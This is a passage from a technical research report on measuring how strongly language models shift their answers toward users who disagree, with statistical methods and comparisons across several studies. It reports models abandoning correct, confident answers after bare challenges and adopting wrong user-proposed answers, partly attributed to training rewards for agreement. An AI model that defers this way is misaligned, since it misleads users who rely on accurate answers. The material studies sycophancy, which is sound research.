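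Kumaran and colleagues also describe the drops as "cliff-like", with fitted slopes between −11.8 and −18.5 per unit of confidence. This steepness, which suggests a threshold rule, is partly a product of calibration. They divided the model's raw scores by 3.3 to calculate its confidence, but the model chose its answers from the undivided scores. On the calibrated scale, a model that answers in exact proportion to its raw probabilities has s = 1/3.3, or 0.30. Near a confidence of 0.77, this gives a slope of about −18.6 if the model is otherwise Bayesian, so the observed drops are no steeper than ordinary sampling would produce. At 0.92 and 0.96, they are much shallower than sampling would produce. This would fit a prior weight below 1, but a curve fitted to confidence instead of log-odds is a poor way to measure that weight.

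### Telling noise from incoherence

The most direct solution is to look at the model's probabilities after the user's message instead of its final choice. In the worked example, suppose the model began 95 percent sure of A. If the model is coherent but noisy, its probability for B after the message should be 17 percent, and its 42 percent switching rate comes from erratic choice. If it discounts its earlier view and chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, its probability for B should be about 42 percent. Decision noise doesn't affect these probabilities, so regressing the log-odds after the message on the log-odds before it gives w as the slope.

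This is straightforward when the model answers immediately, but when it replies at length, the researcher has to decide at what point to measure the probability. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes a procedure that challenges a model's answer to a four-option question, lets it reply freely, and then reads the final answer from the scores it assigns to the option letters. Those scores reflect one reply, so estimating the model's overall probability requires averaging over many. Researchers can also use the separate replies to test Mytsyk and colleagues' rule. If the model decides during its reply whether to obey, the probability for B should be near either 1 or its original level in almost every reply.

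A long reply also gives the model a chance to check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, challenges lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in three tests of Qwen models limited to 96-token replies. With 1,024 tokens, the same uninformative challenges raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points. The user had supplied no information, so the improvement must have come from the model's further reasoning. Fitting r to those switches would wrongly attribute the improvement to the user's reliability. A control that gives the model the same token limit but no challenge would show how much of the shift to subtract.

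The scale of raw probabilities also differs between models. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models moved further toward the wrong answer than their untuned counterparts, by a median of 2.67 on the log-odds scale. But the tuned models' margins were also 3.9 times as spread out. After dividing each model's shifts by the spread of its own margins, they no longer found a reliable difference. As with the calibration constant for Gemma, a difference in scale distorts r but not the slope w, so comparing reliabilities across models requires calibrated probabilities.

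If the final probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can measure the noise separately, using the control in which nobody objects. L is then 0, and the equation reduces to x/s for a model that gives its earlier view full weight. For the questions in the example, the account with s = 3.5 implies that the model should change 47 percent of the answers it held with 60 percent confidence and 30 percent of those it held with 95 percent confidence. Under the account with s = 1, the rates should be 40 and 5 percent.

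A high rate of changed answers in this control may mean that the model chooses erratically, or that it discounts its earlier view whenever someone asks again. In the second case, the discounting has nothing to do with the user, so the researcher should not count it against the coherence of the model's trust. Kumaran and colleagues treat their neutral condition with the first answer hidden as a baseline of this kind, combining sampling variation with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. In that condition, the rate of changed answers fell in a straight line as confidence rose, without the sharp drop that followed opposing advice.

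The control has to contain the same earlier text as the condition it is compared with. Huang and Zhang compared their controls with a memoryless redraw, in which the second answer is another independent sample. When they placed a model's less usual verdict in the conversation, the model returned to its usual one only 53 percent as often as it would with redraws. When the verdict came with a rationale, the figure was 37 to 40 percent. A visible argument therefore makes the model less likely to change its verdict than a bare verdict does, and noise measured after a bare verdict will be too high for a conversation in which the model explained itself.

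Researchers can sometimes separate w from s without an extra measurement. If a model answers immediately and the researcher takes x from its raw token probabilities, s equals the sampling temperature by construction, so noise cannot explain a slope of 0.28 at temperature 1. Noise also cancels out of the slope if the researcher estimates both probabilities by counting answers under the same settings, as Guo and colleagues did, because the same s divides the log-odds before and after the message. Their slope therefore estimates w itself, although their intercept is still L/s. Published values of w from these direct methods range from 0.20 to about 1.1. Separating w from s is hardest when x comes from a confidence rating that the model states in words and the outcome is a single switch, because nothing then links the two scales.

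### Fitting the model to real data

The five-point example had exact rates. Real data consist of counts, and questions with the same prior confidence can respond differently. Guo and colleagues handle both with a binomial mixed model, a regression for counts that lets each question have its own level. If the model gives the user's answer k times in n attempts on question i, then

$$k_i\sim\text{Binomial}(n_i,p_i),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p_i=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

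The intercept β₀ estimates L/s and the slope β₁ estimates w/s. The term b is the question's departure from the average, which reflects its susceptibility, and τ is the standard deviation of those departures. A binomial model can handle counts of 0 or n after the message without correction. Guo and colleagues still use the half-count correction to calculate x and treat x as exactly known, so the slope remains slightly too shallow when the prior is estimated from few answers.

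Leaving out b makes the slope shallower for a different reason. Among questions with the same prior confidence, the model is almost certain to change its answer on some and almost certain to keep it on others. Averaging over these questions pulls the rate toward one half, most strongly where rates are extreme. In one of their simulations, Guo and colleagues gave the questions a standard deviation of 1.4 in log-odds, to match the spread they had measured in Gemma. By a standard approximation, that much variation would reduce a true slope of 1 to about 0.77 in a regression without question effects. An analyst who overlooked this would attribute the difference to noise or a discounted prior.

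With only one answer per question, the researcher cannot separate variation between questions from noise within them, because both make the outcomes less predictable from x. Repeated answers to each question separate the two. If the model changes its answer either nearly always or nearly never on most questions, the variation is between questions. If it changes its answer about half the time on each question, the variation is noise within questions. Ten answers to each of 200 questions can therefore be more useful for this purpose than one answer to each of 2,000.

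The sample size that matters, however, is the number of questions. De Marez and colleagues' comparison of tuned and untuned models contains 28,704 paired observations, but they come from only 87 distinct questions, about 330 per question. If all the observations on a question rose and fell together, an interval calculated as though they were independent would be 18 times too narrow. A bootstrap clustered by question corrects for this. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each drawn question, including those from the control, refits the model, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the estimates is the interval. Calculating r within each repetition is best, because r depends on a ratio of two uncertain quantities whenever the researcher has to divide the intercept by the slope.

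Such an interval applies to new questions from the same source, not to other models. De Marez and colleagues estimated that tuning lowered the flip rate by 7.0 percentage points, with an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 when they resampled questions. When they instead treated the 23 pairs of models as the sample, the benefit was no longer reliable, because tuning helped larger models and often harmed small ones.

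To test coherence, the researcher compares a model with one shared r against a model with a separate r for each condition, such as each band of confidence. The separate values always fit better on the data used to choose them because they have more freedom. The comparison should therefore use questions that were not used to fit either model, and score each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed answers. In the worked example, the best single value under proportional answering is about 0.83. Its average score per answer is about 0.05 lower than that of the five separate values, ignoring sampling error in fitting them. Over 500 new answers, the total gap is about 25, so the separate values make the data about e²⁵ times as probable. A few hundred answers are enough to reject a single r when noise is fixed at 1.

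The researcher should fit a third model with one r and a free value of s. In the example, it predicts almost as well as the five separate values while using only two numbers. That would show that the single value fails in a systematic way, but not that noise is the cause, because a free s and a free w produce the same curve. Held-out prediction can distinguish between different curves, but choosing between explanations of the same curve requires the measurements described above.

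Kumaran and colleagues ran a comparison of this type on four-option factual questions. Their simplest model predicted confidence and switching from prior confidence alone. Later versions added the advice and whether the first answer was visible, and the fullest version gave opposing and supporting advice separate weights. The fullest version scored 17,036 on an estimate of out-of-sample predictive accuracy, and the version with a single weight for advice scored 14,614. The gap is many times larger than the standard errors, which were about 200. The fullest version was fitted to factual questions but also closely predicted responses to a set of math problems. This is good evidence that one weight is not enough. But it does not give a reliability value, because the regression takes confidence and advice accuracy as plain probabilities, and its coefficients are not shifts in log-odds per unit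 of evidence.

### Trust and a reward for agreeing

Even if we knew w and s exactly, we still wouldn't know how to interpret L. A model could move toward the user's answer because it takes the user to be reliable, or because its training rewarded agreement, and both can have exactly the same effect on its answers.

Guo and colleagues show how this happens in training. Suppose the training pays a reward R whenever the model gives the answer that someone has suggested, and charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the probabilities it started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The best the model can do is multiply its starting probability for the suggested answer by e^{R/β} and rescale the rest. This adds R/β to the answer's log-odds and leaves the other options in the same proportions to one another.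 A Bayesian who trusts the user does the same thing, with ln(r(K − 1)/(1 − r)) in place of R/β. The numerator of the switching equation becomes

$$w\,x+L_{\text{trust}}+\frac{R}{\beta}$$

and data from a single condition reveal only the sum of the last two terms. On a two-option question, a total shift of 1.39 could come from a user whom the model takes to be right 80 percent of the time, with no reward for agreeing. It could equally come from a user taken to be right 65 percent of the time and a reward worth 0.77, or from a user taken to be guessing and a reward worth 1.39.

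To build an example in which they knew both parts, Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 800 synthetic four-option questions with hints from two sources. One source carried no information, and the other was right about 47.5 percent of the time, which justifies a shift of 1. They then rewarded the network for choosing the hinted answer, equally for both sources, with R = 1 and β = 0.6. Afterward, even the uninformative source moved the answers substantially, and the informative one moved them further. At these settings R/β is 1.67, which would make a source that guesses among four options look as though it were right 64 percent of the time. (Guo and colleagues report shifts; the conversion to reliability is this report's.) The shift in the trained network was not exactly 1.67, because the training also changed its answers to questions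 without hints. The example shows that a reward can produce shifts that look like trust, but Guo and colleagues do not claim that this explains the language models they tested.

The same ambiguity arises if the reward affects which answer the model chooses but not what it believes. Suppose a model values a correct answer at 1 and agreement with the user at g, and picks the answer with the higher expected value. On a two-option question, it switches to the user's answer, B, when its probability for B exceeds (1 − g)/2. If it takes the user to be guessing, the user's message doesn't change its beliefs, so it gives up any answer it held with confidence below (1 + g)/2, which is 0.80 when g = 0.6. A model that values only correctness and takes the user's reliability to be r = 0.80 would switch in exactly the same cases.

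If the reward for agreement affects only the model's choice of answer, an undistorted measure of the model's belief would show that the belief never changed. But if training has built the reward into the answer probabilities, reading those probabilities gives the same sum as before. Reading them may therefore not help with this problem, even though it is the best way to separate noise from incoherence.

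Experiments confirm that incentives alone can move answers about as far as testimony does. De Marez and colleagues found that a bribe, offered for giving a particular wrong answer, flipped 33 percent of answers, while a moderately confident user's belief flipped 34 percent. Offering a reward without naming an answer flipped fewer than 1 percent. The bribe may also act partly as testimony, since a model might infer that the person offering it believes the answer.

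Changing the training reward also has a large effect. Mytsyk and colleagues retrained SmolLM3 3B with a reward for answers that were more common among the model's own samples than those samples predicted. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included a user's opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent. Nothing in the prompts described the users as less reliable than before, so a reliability fitted to the new answers would fall even though the source had not changed. The experiment used one training run and 100 test questions. It also cannot show what caused the original answer changes, because the new reward could have reduced whatever in the model functions as trust.

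Separating the two terms requires a change that affects only one of them. The table lists some candidate changes and the response each account predicts if the model treats the information in the prompt as true.

| Change in the experiment | If the shift is trust | If the shift is a reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the stated reliability to chance | Falls to 0 | Stays positive |
| Describe the source as worse than chance | Reverses | Stays positive |
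| Use four options instead of two, with the same stated reliability | Rises by 1.10 | Stays the same |
| Attribute the claim to an equally accurate third party | Stays the same | Shrinks, if the reward is for pleasing the user |
| Offer a payment for accuracy, or penalize agreement | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Keep the user from seeing the final answer | Stays the same | Shrinks, if the reward depends on the user's reaction |

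Varying the stated reliability is the most informative of these because it estimates both terms at once. When the measured shift is plotted against the log-odds shift that the stated figure would justify, it should rise with a slope of 1. Its height where the justified shift is 0 is the part that trust cannot explain. Guo and colleagues found such a remainder in both models they tested this way. This interpretation still depends on the model's estimate of reliability following the stated figure. A model that ignores all statements about accuracy and treats every source as fairly reliable would also shift when the stated accuracy is at chance, but because of misplaced trust.

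Comparing the user with a third party fails in a different way if training rewarded the model for agreeing with anyone. Guo and colleagues' synthetic training did this by applying the reward to any suggested answer, whoever had suggested it. A model trained this way would agree with strangers as readily as with its user, so the comparison would show no difference to attribute to the reward. Having the source say that the answer is *not* B does not separate the accounts either, since both a trusting model and an agreeable one should move away from B. It does rule out the simpler explanation that the model repeats whichever option the prompt mentions.

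## Does one value hold from uncertain to confident answers?

The simplest test of coherence compares questions the model was unsure about with questions it was nearly certain about. A single r requires the same log-odds shift L at every level of prior confidence, so the test checks whether the prior weight w equals 1.

If w is below 1, the implied reliability r rises with the model's confidence in the answer the user disputes, so r is highest when the user's answer is least probable by the model's own estimate. Suppose w is 0.5, and r is 0.80 on a two-option question where the model gives both options equal probability. If the model gives A a probability of 90 percent and the user says B, the shift grows from 1.39 to 2.49 and r becomes 0.92. At 99 percent, r is 0.98.

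A model could pass the test without trusting its user, because a fixed reward for agreeing would produce the same result. A failure rules out a single r, unless the model has a good reason to trust users more on some questions than on others.

### When trust may vary with confidence

A Bayesian who is unsure how reliable a user is makes the same shift in response to the user's first message, however confident the Bayesian was beforehand. So a model that is 95 percent sure of A should not discount a first message saying B more than an uncertain model would, even though the disagreement may seem a reason to suspect the user.

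Suppose the model thinks the user is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 95 percent of the time on two-option questions, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If B is right, the probability that the user says "B" is the average of 0.95 and 0.5, which is 0.725. If A is right, the probability that the user says "B" is the average of 0.05 and 0.5, which is 0.275. The ratio is 2.6 and L is 0.97, and neither depends on the model's opinion about A and B.

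If the model was 95 percent sure of A and the user says B, the probability that the user is an expert falls from 50 to 16 percent. The resulting rise in the probability of B, from 5 to 12 percent, already accounts for that drop. A model that first lowered its trust in the user and then used the lower figure to calculate the shift would count the disagreement twice and raise B to only 7 percent.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general form of this result. They consider someone who has heard a description of how a source produces its messages but does not fully believe it. If σ is the described process, ρ is the alternative the listener has in mind, and τ is the listener's trust in the description, then a message s favoring B over A produces the shift

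$$L=\ln\frac{\tau\,\sigma(s\mid B)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid B)}{\tau\,\sigma(s\mid A)+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid A)}$$

The prior probabilities of A and B do not appear in it. But they determine how much the listener trusts the source afterward, so the result applies only to the first message from a given user.

By the same formula, when the model fully trusts the user, the effect of a bare challenge depends only on the ratio of the user's two objection rates. The rates themselves also matter if the model suspects that some users object to everything. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this user does. If the user is described as objecting to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 1.5. With rates of 40 and 10 percent, which have the same ratio, the factor is only 1.27. Noor and Yang compare this to an email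 asking for money, which is more suspicious from an acquaintance than from a relative because acquaintances so rarely ask.

Confidence can therefore matter legitimately if it is correlated with how users behave. If users seldom object on easy questions, a wary model should move less when they do, which gives a prior weight above 1. If users are more accurate on easy questions, the weight should be below 1. To calculate how far below, let m be the log-odds of the model's own answer, and suppose the log-odds that the user is right are a + bm. When the user contradicts the model on a two-option question, the log-odds of the user's answer go from −m to a − (1 − b)m, so the prior weight is 1 − b. If the user is exactly as accurate as the model at every level of difficulty, then a is 0, b is 1 and the weight is 0, so a Bayesian would end at 50 percent after every disagreement, however sure it had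 been.

To justify a slope this way, a researcher has to show that real users' accuracy rises with the model's confidence, or tell the model in the prompt that it does. Otherwise, they could justify any slope after the fact by choosing a suitable assumption about users.

### Two measurements that disagree

The two studies with the most direct estimates of the prior weight reach opposite conclusions. Guo and colleagues found values close to 1 for a professor, a friend and a dog, using target options that the model chose between 10 and 90 percent of the time without a hint. Kawada and Kellis found values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic, and between 0.30 and 0.85 when the proposed number came in a sentence from the user. Tool outputs gave lower weights than user sentences in all nine models.

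| Study | Model | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, three sources | Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.06 to 1.09 |
| | Gemma 4 E2B | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Kawada and Kellis, user's sentence | Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.30, 0.33, 0.45, 0.44 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B, 31B | 0.60, 0.61 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 0.51, 0.65 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |

Neither study reports reliabilities, but converting the weights into reliabilities with the formula for r shows how large the disagreement is. The lowest weight Guo and colleagues found was 0.916, for Gemma and the dog, where the average shift was about 2.08. As the target's prior probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the implied reliability falls from about 0.76 to 0.69. With the same average shift and a weight of 0.5, it would fall from 0.89 to 0.47. A single reliability therefore describes Gemma's behavior reasonably well, but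 a model with a weight of 0.5 would need a different one at each level of confidence.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Guo and colleagues give a 95 percent interval for each of their nine weights, and none extends below 0.79. Seven of the intervals include 1, and the other two, for Qwen with the dog and the friend, lie slightly above it. Kawada and Kellis report weights with standard errors below 0.02.

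Another result from Guo and colleagues supports a weight near 1 without using the target option. If a model discounts its whole earlier view, the odds between options that nobody mentioned should also shrink. A weight of 0.5 would turn odds of 3 to 1 between two such options into 1.7 to 1. After correcting for finite samples, they found exponents between 0.89 and 1.17, where 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In Qwen, odds of 3 to 1 rose to about 3.5 to 1.

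A straight-line fit could miss one kind of confidence-dependent trust. When the target's prior probability is near 0.9, the model already favors it, so the professor is agreeing with the model. If the model allowed for professors being more accurate on easy questions, the shift would be larger at both ends of the range than in the middle, and the overall slope could still be 1. With b = 0.5, a rough two-way calculation puts the ends about 1.1 above the middle. The smoothed curves for Qwen and SmolLM3 vary by at most 0.66 from top to bottom, so these models do not make an allowance that large. Gemma's curves vary by up to 1.05, so the range alone can't show whether Gemma does.

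Guo and colleagues' results also count against the rule that Mytsyk and colleagues proposed, in which a model obeys the user a fixed share of the time and otherwise ignores them. To produce a shift of 2.4 for a target at 50 percent, the model would have to obey 83 percent of the time. That rate would shift a target at 10 percent by 3.9 and one at 90 percent by 1.9, a drop of about 2. The largest drop in the fitted lines was 0.37. One of the three models was SmolLM3, the model that Mytsyk and colleagues retrained.

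Kawada and Kellis have the reverse problem. Their models' initial probabilities still affect the answers, since all the user-sentence weights are well above 0, but they are heavily discounted. If one wrong number was 100 times less probable than another before the user spoke, a weight of 0.5 shrinks the ratio to 10, so the user's support counted ten times as much for the less plausible number. If the implied odds that the user is right were 4 to 1 for the plausible number, they would be 40 to 1 for the implausible one, which corresponds to a rise in implied probability from 0.80 to 0.98.

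These weights come from answer probabilities. When Kawada and Kellis instead predicted whether a model adopted the number, the corresponding coefficients were between 0.07 and 0.49, because each is the weight divided by the decision noise. Someone with only the final answers would have concluded that the models discount their own views even more than they do.

### What could explain the gap

The models that Guo and colleagues tested reasoned before every answer, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities of an immediate answer. Neither study measured the weight with and without reasoning in the same model. Reasoning can change how often a model follows a suggestion. On Kawada and Kellis's circuit and gene-reading problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 93 percent of wrong proposals when it had to answer at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45 percent in the third of its replies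 with the least working and 21 percent in the third with the most. Most of the other models wrote little working even when allowed to. These results do not show that reasoning brings the weight w closer to 1, because the adoption rate can also fall when L is smaller and w is unchanged.

The evidence from Kumaran and colleagues is indirect because their models answered two-option questions immediately. When the adviser disagreed, an S-shaped curve explained 96 percent of the variation in Gemma 3 12B's switching, compared with 69 percent for a straight line. For each stated accuracy, a single r predicts a threshold-like drop in switching, so the curve's shape alone doesn't indicate incoherence.

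The spacing of the drops is more informative. As the stated accuracy rose from 50 to 70 percent, the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This is a rise of 1.97 in log-odds, while the log-odds of the stated accuracy rose by only 0.85. Since the crossing point lies at L/w, this implies a weight of about 0.43 if Gemma responded to the change in stated accuracy exactly as a Bayesian would. Alternatively, Gemma could have a weight of 1 and overreact to the stated accuracy.

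Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's confidence after the advice with that of a Bayesian. When an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees, a Bayesian's confidence falls from 70 to 37 percent, from 95 to 83 percent, or from 99 to 96 percent, so the drop is small when confidence is high. The model's drops did not follow this pattern. If the model's weight is below 1, then a model answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning behaves like the ones Kawada and Kellis tested, which would make reasoning a better explanation than question format. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one model with a calibration error of 9 percentage points.

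The format could matter because a hint on a four-option question points to something already in the prompt, while a proposed number in arithmetic may be one the model would almost never have produced. If a number's appearance in the prompt were enough to make the model likely to repeat it, implausible numbers would gain the most and the slope would fall. Kawada and Kellis tested for repetition by keeping the number in the prompt but attributing it to an unrelated problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the boost to the number's log-probability from 2.14 to 0.09, and acceptance from 86 to 33 percent. In a Qwen model, however, the unrelated number gained more than the proposed one, so repetition could still contribute there. Outside arithmetic, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 on word problems, logical constraints and physics. Low weights are therefore not limited to arithmetic, but there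 is still no comparison between open answers and listed options in one model.

Model size is a poor explanation. Guo and colleagues tested models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and say that their result may not hold for much larger ones. But some of the models with low weights are almost as small. Qwen3 4B had a weight of 0.30 with a user's sentence, and Ministral 3B had 0.13 on word problems. Within the Qwen3 and Llama families, the weight tends to rise with size, so small models should be further from 1. Gemma 4 E2B and E4B belong to the same family and are close in size, yet their weights were about 0.92 and 0.60.

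The range of confidence explains at most part of the gap. Prior probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 cover 4.4 units of log-odds. The arithmetic proposals cover much more, since a model's most probable wrong answer alone often led the correct one by several units. Both studies could be right if the weight is 1 in the middle of the range and lower toward the extremes. Kawada and Kellis checked for curvature across eight bins and found a quadratic term of no more than 0.02. A term of 0.02 would change the slope by 0.04 per unit of log-odds, so the slope would take 12.5 units to rise from 0.5 to 1.

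The behavior of the first study's models above 90 percent is still unknown. Their shifts shrank as the target's probability approached 1, and Guo and colleagues show that finite samples alone could cause this. But the shifts also shrank in the small network they trained, whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. Rewarding that network for following hints had also changed its answers without hints, which made some targets more probable before the hint and so reduced the measured shift. In a real model, a weight below 1 near certainty could therefore come from training rather than from finite samples.

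Guo and colleagues tested one target per question, so their slope compares different questions. Kawada and Kellis compared different proposals for the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed, so their low weights cannot come from a belief that users are more accurate on easy problems.

Slopes below 1 could come from a belief about which mistakes users make. Someone who slips on 4 × 28 + 15 is more likely to say 137 than 90, so hearing 137 is weaker evidence for 137 than hearing 90 is for 90. In Kawada and Kellis's formula for a rational receiver, the shift falls as the proposed mistake becomes more common. However, they treat the shift as constant within a problem, which is correct only if all mistakes are equally likely. Suppose that whenever the model finds one wrong number ten times as probable as another, mistaken users give it about three times as often. A Bayesian who knew this would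 show a slope of 0.5.

The tool results make this defense hard to accept. A person is more likely than a faulty calculator to make the slips a language model makes, so a Bayesian's weight should be lower with people, but the models' weights were lower with tools. The professor's mistakes on exam questions should also cluster on tempting options, yet the weights there were near 1. Still, researchers could test the defense directly by telling the model how a source's mistakes are distributed.

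Measurement error may also flatten the slope. The probability a model gives a particular number can depend on details of the prompt that have little to do with the model's confidence in that number. If those details change when the prompt includes a proposal, they flatten the slope as sampling noise does. A true weight of 1 would appear as 0.5 if they accounted for half the variation in prior log-odds between proposals. Comparing the log-odds from two differently worded prompts, neither containing a proposal, would show how large this effect is, because the slope should be 1 without it.

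One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could give Gemma 4 E2B and E4B the same four-option questions, name each option in turn, and measure both models with and without reasoning. Asking some of the questions without listing the options would then isolate the effect of the format.

### Confident answers that models give up

The disagreement about w matters most for answers the model was nearly certain of, because small differences in slope produce large differences at high confidence. Several studies have found that models give up such answers after an unsupported objection, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

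In the multiple-choice tests in *Room to Reconsider*, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Even when Qwen3 4B could reply at length, it abandoned 11.3 percent of the correct answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence, and the figure for OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was 12.8 percent. These rates are not much lower than those for all correct answers on exam questions, which were 13.6 and 19.7 percent respectively.

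A single r does not easily explain this if the model always picks the option it finds most probable. Overturning an answer held with 90 percent confidence requires an r of at least 0.90, if the user misjudges right and wrong answers equally often. A user with that r should also overturn every answer with a smaller lead over its nearest rival, so confidence should separate the abandoned answers from the kept ones almost perfectly. For Qwen3 4B, a randomly chosen abandoned answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen kept one only about 80 percent of the time, so confidence matters, but something else also affects which answers the model gives up.

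Some of these changes may not be responses to the user. About 6 percent of Qwen3 4B's replies hit the length limit, and the model abandoned 38.7 percent of its correct answers in those, compared with 12.4 percent in complete replies. Some of the other changes may come from further reasoning, but only a control that lets the model reason at the same length could show this. The 90 percent is also a raw token probability. With the correction that Gemma 3 12B needed, it would become 66 percent, and an r of 0.66 would be enough to justify a switch on a two-option question. The right correction for Qwen3 4B could be quite different.

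Huang and Zhang found that changes in moral verdicts depended much more strongly on the model's confidence. They compared vignettes on which a model gave the same verdict in all 21 draws with those on which at least 4 of the 21 differed. Across ten models, an opposing opinion changed the verdict 39.7 percentage points more often on the divided vignettes, after subtracting the control. For a hedged objection without an opposing verdict, the difference was 36.5 points. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its verdicts did not change at any level of confidence.

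The unanimous vignettes still contributed about half of the total effect for the three models most affected by the opinion, because there were so many more of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, after subtracting the control, the opinion changed the verdict in 91.7 percent of replies on the ten divided vignettes and 17.5 percent on the unanimous ones. The average over all vignettes, 25.5 percent, was not typical of either group.

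It is tempting to conclude that Sonnet 5 gives up verdicts it is certain of, and therefore that no single r could fit. But 21 identical draws don't show certainty. Treat the two effects as switching rates, and suppose the less common verdict had a prior probability of about one third on the divided vignettes. With a weight of 1, the opinion's shift there is 3.1, which implies a reliability of 0.96. The same shift produces 17.5 percent switching on the unanimous vignettes if the less common verdict had a probability of about 1 percent. A verdict that rare would fail to appear in 21 draws about four times out of five. (These figures are arithmetic from the reported effects; Huang and Zhang do not estimate reliabilities.)

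A weight of 0.5 fits equally well if the less common verdict had a probability of about 1 in 5,000. Distinguishing the two values of w requires far more draws, since even a verdict with a probability of 1 percent takes about 300 draws to appear at least once with 95 percent certainty. The average of 17.5 percent could also come from a few vignettes on which Sonnet 5 almost always switches and many on which it never does. In that case the relevant difference would be between vignettes, and neither value of w would describe it.

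## Does one value hold across subjects and individual questions?

A model should trust its user more on some subjects than on others. A user who says that their sister lives in Leeds is almost certainly right, while a user who corrects a calculation in quantum mechanics may well be wrong. Differences between subjects in the inferred reliability r are therefore incoherent only if they match no plausible difference in what users know. A model that used the same r for both of these claims would be coherent, but it would misjudge how reliable users are on at least one of them.

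### Comparing implied reliability with what users know

To test for this, a researcher can fit a separate log-odds shift for each subject and compare it with how often users are right about that subject. Subjects with few questions will often give extreme estimates by chance. Partial pooling corrects for this by assuming that the true shifts of all subjects come from one distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and moving each estimate toward μ:

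$$\tilde L_d=\lambda_d\hat L_d+(1-\lambda_d)\mu,\qquad \lambda_d=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+SE_d^2}$$

Here L̂ is the subject's own estimate and SE is its standard error. Suppose the average shift on two-option questions is 1.39 (r = 0.80) and σ is 0.5. Suppose also that a few history questions give a shift of 2.94 (r = 0.95) with a standard error of 0.5. The pooled estimate is halfway between the two shifts, at 2.17, so r for history is 0.90. With enough history questions to bring the standard error down to 0.1, the pooled estimate would stay close to 2.94.

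The researcher then needs the users' accuracy in each subject, which can be a figure stated in the prompt or the score of real people on the same questions. The score should cover all the questions, including those on which the user and the model agree. If the user and the model are each right 80 percent of the time on two-option questions and err independently, the user is right in half of their disagreements. The correct r is still 0.80, because the model's prior confidence already accounts for the chance that the model is right.

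The simplest test is whether the fitted values rank the subjects in the same order as the accuracies do. A random order would match one time in 120 with five subjects, but one time in six with three. A stricter test plots the fitted shifts against the shifts that the accuracies would justify. For a well-informed Bayesian, the points would fall on a line through the origin with slope 1. Both tests require the researcher to calibrate the model's confidence separately in each subject. If a model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be in law but correct elsewhere, a user whom it takes to be right 80 percent of the time will seem to have an r of 0.94 in law.

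### How much responses vary between subjects

Kawada and Kellis did not measure or state how accurate users are in each subject, so their results cannot complete this test, but they show how much a model's response to a proposed answer depends on the subject. On word problems, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the proposed answer in 33 percent of trials and gave its own in 29 percent. Each logic problem was a formula with true-or-false variables, and a valid answer had to satisfy every clause. On these problems, Llama adopted invalid proposals essentially every time and never offered its own solution, and all twelve models adopted at least 93 percent of the invalid proposals.

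Some of this difference could arise without any difference in trust. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments. If only one is valid and a source spreads its mistakes evenly, a suggestion from a source that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds that the suggested assignment is valid by 4,092. On a four-option question, a suggestion from the same source multiplies the odds by 12. Valid assignments are also hard to find, so a model often has no answer of its own. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6 percent of the formulas unaided.

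Checking an assignment is much easier than finding one. In separate trials where they could write out their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 percent of the invalid assignments. Qwen3 32B rejected all of them, yet it adopted every one when asked to solve the formula. When the models had to judge an assignment in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. They may therefore have adopted invalid assignments because they answered before checking them.

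Two harder sets of problems allow a better comparison. In one, the models used second-order perturbation theory to calculate how a small disturbance changes a quantum system's energy. In the other, they assigned genotypes to the members of a family.

| Model | Quantum problems solved unaided | Wrong quantum proposals adopted | Genetics problems solved unaided | Wrong genetics proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
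| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 96% | 14% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.9% | 80% | 17% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 84% | 16% | 18% |

These models deferred more on the problems they could solve. All three were better at checking proposals in genetics than in quantum mechanics, so adoption depended more on whether they could check an answer than on whether they could produce one. If Llama 3.3 70B's confidence on the quantum problems matched its accuracy, switching to the proposed answer would normally require the source to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. It is hard to justify assuming that users correcting quantum mechanics are that reliable. However, the model solved these problems when it could write out its working. On related physics and biology problems, most models wrote very little after seeing a proposed answer, so their confidence when they adopted it may have been much lower.

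The prior weight also varies by subject, which complicates comparing reliabilities. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and domain, covering word problems, logic and physics. Some weights on quantum and genetics problems were close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic. Suppose it took the user to be right 80 percent of the time in both subjects when it was undecided between two options. If it were 90 percent sure of its own answer, r would be 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.96 on logic. Kawada and Kellis report the weights, and the reliabilities here are calculated using the formula for r. A researcher should therefore compare subjects at the same level of prior confidence, because differences in r may otherwise reflect only how confident the model was in each.

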